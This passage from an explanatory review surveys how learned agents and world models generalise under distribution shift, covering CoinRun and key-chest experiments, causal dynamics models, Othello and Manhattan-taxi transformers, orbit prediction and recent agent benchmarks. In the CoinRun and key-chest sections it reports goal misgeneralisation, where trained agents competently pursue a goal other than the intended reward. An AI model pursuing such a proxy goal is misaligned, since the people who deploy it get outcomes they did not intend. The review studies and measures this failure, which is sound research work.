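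Later methods use other kinds of information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, and does not require the agent to act in the environment during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change the system's starting state to find inputs the agent should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

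### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is still competent but pursues something other than the reward.

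Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents could cope with a coin anywhere in the level if its position had varied within the rightmost fifth during training. This variation helps for the same reason that domain randomisation does.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collected keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The regret from this delay depends on how much future rewards are discounted. An agent that opens a chest 100 steps late loses 63% of the chest's value with a discount factor of 0.99, but nothing without discounting.

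Langosco and colleagues compare their CoinRun agents with a policy that can't see the coin and sometimes hits it by accident, not with the best policy. The best policy would collect every reachable coin, so each one an agent misses adds to its regret. The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents on ordinary training levels, but on altered levels they counted missed coins. The two failure rates therefore don't show how much of the loss on the altered levels came from a lack of skill and how much from the wrong goal.

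### Wrong goals and wrong models

To separate the two, write V(π) for the expected utility of a policy π in the shifted environment. Let π* be the best policy, and let π_g be the best policy for the goal that the agent actually pursues. The agent's regret is then

$$\delta=\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_g)\big]+\big[V(\pi_g)-V(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from the wrong goal. The second includes the loss from a wrong model and from any failure to plan or act well.

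In an invented example, the best player collects the coin in 95% of the altered levels. A perfect player whose only goal is to reach the right end collects it by accident in 40% of them, and the trained agent collects it in 35%. The agent's regret is 0.60 coins per level, of which 0.55 comes from the wrong goal and 0.05 from everything else. If the agent collected the coin in 98% of the training levels, its score fell by 0.63 coins per level. Some of that fall is not regret, because the altered levels are harder even for the best player.

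The calculation requires knowing the agent's goal, which its behaviour may not reveal. An agent that wants coins but is certain they are always at the right end would behave like one that wants to reach the right end. Richens and colleagues point out that one can assign some world model and utility function even to a policy that acts at random. Their method for recovering transition probabilities avoids part of this problem because the observer sets the agent's goals and checks whether the agent achieves them.

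Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved. The test can therefore distinguish competent from incompetent behaviour. But it doesn't rule out a wrong model, because an agent with the right goal and an outdated map could also walk straight to the old location.

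The CoinRun agent's network has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level whether or not there was a coin, so its error was about what causes reward. In an influence diagram, this error is a wrong arrow into the utility node. A wrong goal can therefore result from confusing correlation with causation. However, the actor didn't follow the critic exactly. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

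An experimenter can also tell the agent its goal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) proposes a test in which an agent first explores an environment without rewards, then gets an explicit objective in an altered version of it. If the agent understands the objective, a poor result must come from its model or its planning.

### Dynamics models with fewer links

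Agents with explicit world models allow a more direct test of whether causal structure helps. A dense world model predicts each variable from the action and every variable in the current state. In a room with two doors and a clock, for instance, its prediction for one door can go wrong when the clock shows a time that never occurred in training. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, remove such links. For each pair of variables, they compare a prediction of the next value of variable j that uses variable i with one that doesn't, and keep the link if

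$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s'_j\mid a,s)}{p(s'_j\mid a,s_{-i})}\right]\ge\text{threshold}$$

where s₋ᵢ is the current state without variable i. They prove that, with exact probabilities, this kind of test identifies the causal links if the agent sees the whole state, no variable affects another within the same time step, and a few other conditions hold.

In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated environments, an action changes the colour of one of ten objects, which can change the colours of others. The objects' positions have no effect on their colours. All the models predicted about equally well on familiar states. When the researchers moved the objects to positions outside the training range, the dense models' accuracy at predicting colours dropped by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex cases, while the causal model's accuracy hardly changed. In a second environment, which had a robot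 arm, the causal model got about 90% of the 552 possible links right, so it was only approximately causal. It still predicted better than the dense models on unfamiliar states.

Agents that planned with the causal model also got more reward on unfamiliar states in tasks such as matching colours and lifting a cube. These states differed only in variables that don't matter for the tasks, so the best achievable reward stayed the same. Any fall in an agent's reward is therefore an equal rise in its regret, which is not true of most shifts.

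But these rewards don't depend only on the world model. Each agent also learned to predict its reward, and the causal agent's reward predictor left out the irrelevant variables that the dense agents' predictors included. The dense agents could have lost reward because they mispredicted what would happen or because they mispredicted the reward for it. The test on colour predictions avoids this ambiguity. It also uses the kind of shift that favours a causal model most, since it changes only inputs that such a model doesn't use. If the rule by which one object's colour affects another's had changed, the causal model would have been wrong about that rule too.

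Wang and colleagues' method works on lists of variables, not on images. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds a causal module to world models that learn from images, and reports that the module improves generalisation and makes counterfactual predictions more consistent.

### The Othello board

Sequence models learn to predict the next item in a series, and any model of the environment they contain is implicit. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules, and it came to encode the state of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout when trained on the game.

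The games a network is trained on affect how well this knowledge survives a shift. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two of Li and colleagues' networks by forcing unexpected but legal moves during a game. The network trained on synthetic games still made almost no illegal moves. The one trained on championship games failed immediately, although the two had looked similar on earlier tests. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so championship games contain less information about what happens after a bad move.

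The board encoded in a network's internal activity may also be less useful for new tasks than it appears. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained networks a little further training on tasks that depend only on the board. The networks often gave different answers for identical boards. When trained to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. They had apparently learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not always enough for other tasks.

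### Taxi routes with detours

The main experiment in the 2024 study used taxi rides in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Some learned from shortest paths and others from random walks through the streets. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path in 97% of new trips.

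Vafa and colleagues then sometimes replaced the network's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, as if a street were closed. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
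| 50% | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% | 100% |

Regret can be read from the last column because a valid route always remained after a detour. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest paths had a regret of 94 percentage points. Its training sequences averaged about 41 items, or roughly 38 turns. With a 1% chance, about a third of routes that long contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour usually made the network fail.

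The detours changed the taxi's position but not the streets, so the networks never had to update their maps. Vafa and colleagues attributed the failures to incoherent maps. They found that the networks often allowed different continuations after two routes that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. The map they reconstructed from the routes of the network trained on random walks contained impossible streets.

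They also explain why a high rate of legal predictions is weak evidence of an accurate world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

More recent work supports only part of this diagnosis. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the internal activity of the network trained on random walks. From this activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the network's internal record of its position to an intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the turn that would have been correct from there. The network failed mainly because it lost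 track of its position. This was most likely after at least 60 turns with the destination still at least 20 turns away, a situation that was very rare in training.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position reduced the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7% in a test without detours. In their version of the detour test, it raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score. The remaining failures could come from position errors that the correction didn't fix, or from something else. At least some of the network's regret therefore came from failing to apply a good map, rather than from a wrong map or a wrong goal.

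The network had also learned to imitate random walks rather than pursue a passenger's goal, so it wandered and often overshot the destination even when it made no illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found an internal direction they could adjust to make its routes more direct or more random. A long route is therefore not evidence that the network's map is wrong.

The original diagnosis still looks right for networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one such network, and the network almost never succeeded with detours. It still tracked the direction of its destination well, which is enough for many ordinary trips.

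*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also tries to separate map errors from planning errors, by choosing test trips that require plans no longer than those in training. It trains networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size and found that this training produced a much better map, raising the share of recoverable street connections from 81.9% to 94.8%, but increased success with detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

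### Orbits without gravity

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues asks whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. On new ones, its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law says is proportional to

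$$\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r.

The predicted forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with no dependence on distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

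That comparison is partly unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the transformer could learn little about planets' masses from their positions. This could explain why a mass is missing from its formulas, but not why they show no consistent dependence on distance, which can be learned from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues' test changed the network's task but not its environment, so it doesn't measure regret under a distribution shift. A test that changed the sun's mass would. If the mass suddenly doubled, a planet on a circular orbit would swing in to a third of its former distance and complete each orbit in 38% of the former time. A predictor that had learned only to continue the observed curve would keep predicting the old circle. The network's poor force predictions are a reason to expect this failure, but the experiment doesn't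 demonstrate it.

They also found that networks tend to treat different states alike if the same next moves are legal in both. They take this as a sign that the networks rely on shortcuts instead of the true state. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network with the accurate map, where it limits the damage from errors in position, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns will still make a legal turn.

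### Language-model agents and learned simulators

Recent benchmarks test whether large language models can predict or adapt to environments they haven't trained on. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model as a simulator and compares its predicted responses with real ones, collected by running five advanced agents on nine sets of tasks. This measures the simulator's error on actions those agents chose. As with MuZero, an agent that plans with the simulator may choose different actions, for which the error could be larger.

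*World Agent* (2026) tests eight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, on keeping a simulated world running and on predicting how it will develop. A simulation engine computes the correct answers, including those to counterfactual questions, so the benchmark can detect models that predict actual events well but counterfactual ones poorly. Its scores measure model error, and how much regret that error causes depends on the decisions made using the model.

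*AdaExploreBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring regret. An agent faces a series of cases in which a hidden rule determines how strong an intervention should be. In some series, the rule changes without warning. One relevant factor is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor reverses.

A simplified version shows how much such a change can reduce accuracy. Suppose three factors, a, b and c, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent should intervene if their sum is positive. After the change, it should intervene if d − b + c is positive, where d is a new factor of the same kind. If the agent keeps using the old rule, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing.

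Its regret compared with a policy that knows the new rule is 0.50 per case. Some of this loss is unavoidable without a warning, because no agent could know at the first case after the change that the rule was different. Measuring how much an agent loses by adapting poorly would require comparing it with the best policy that also has to discover the change.
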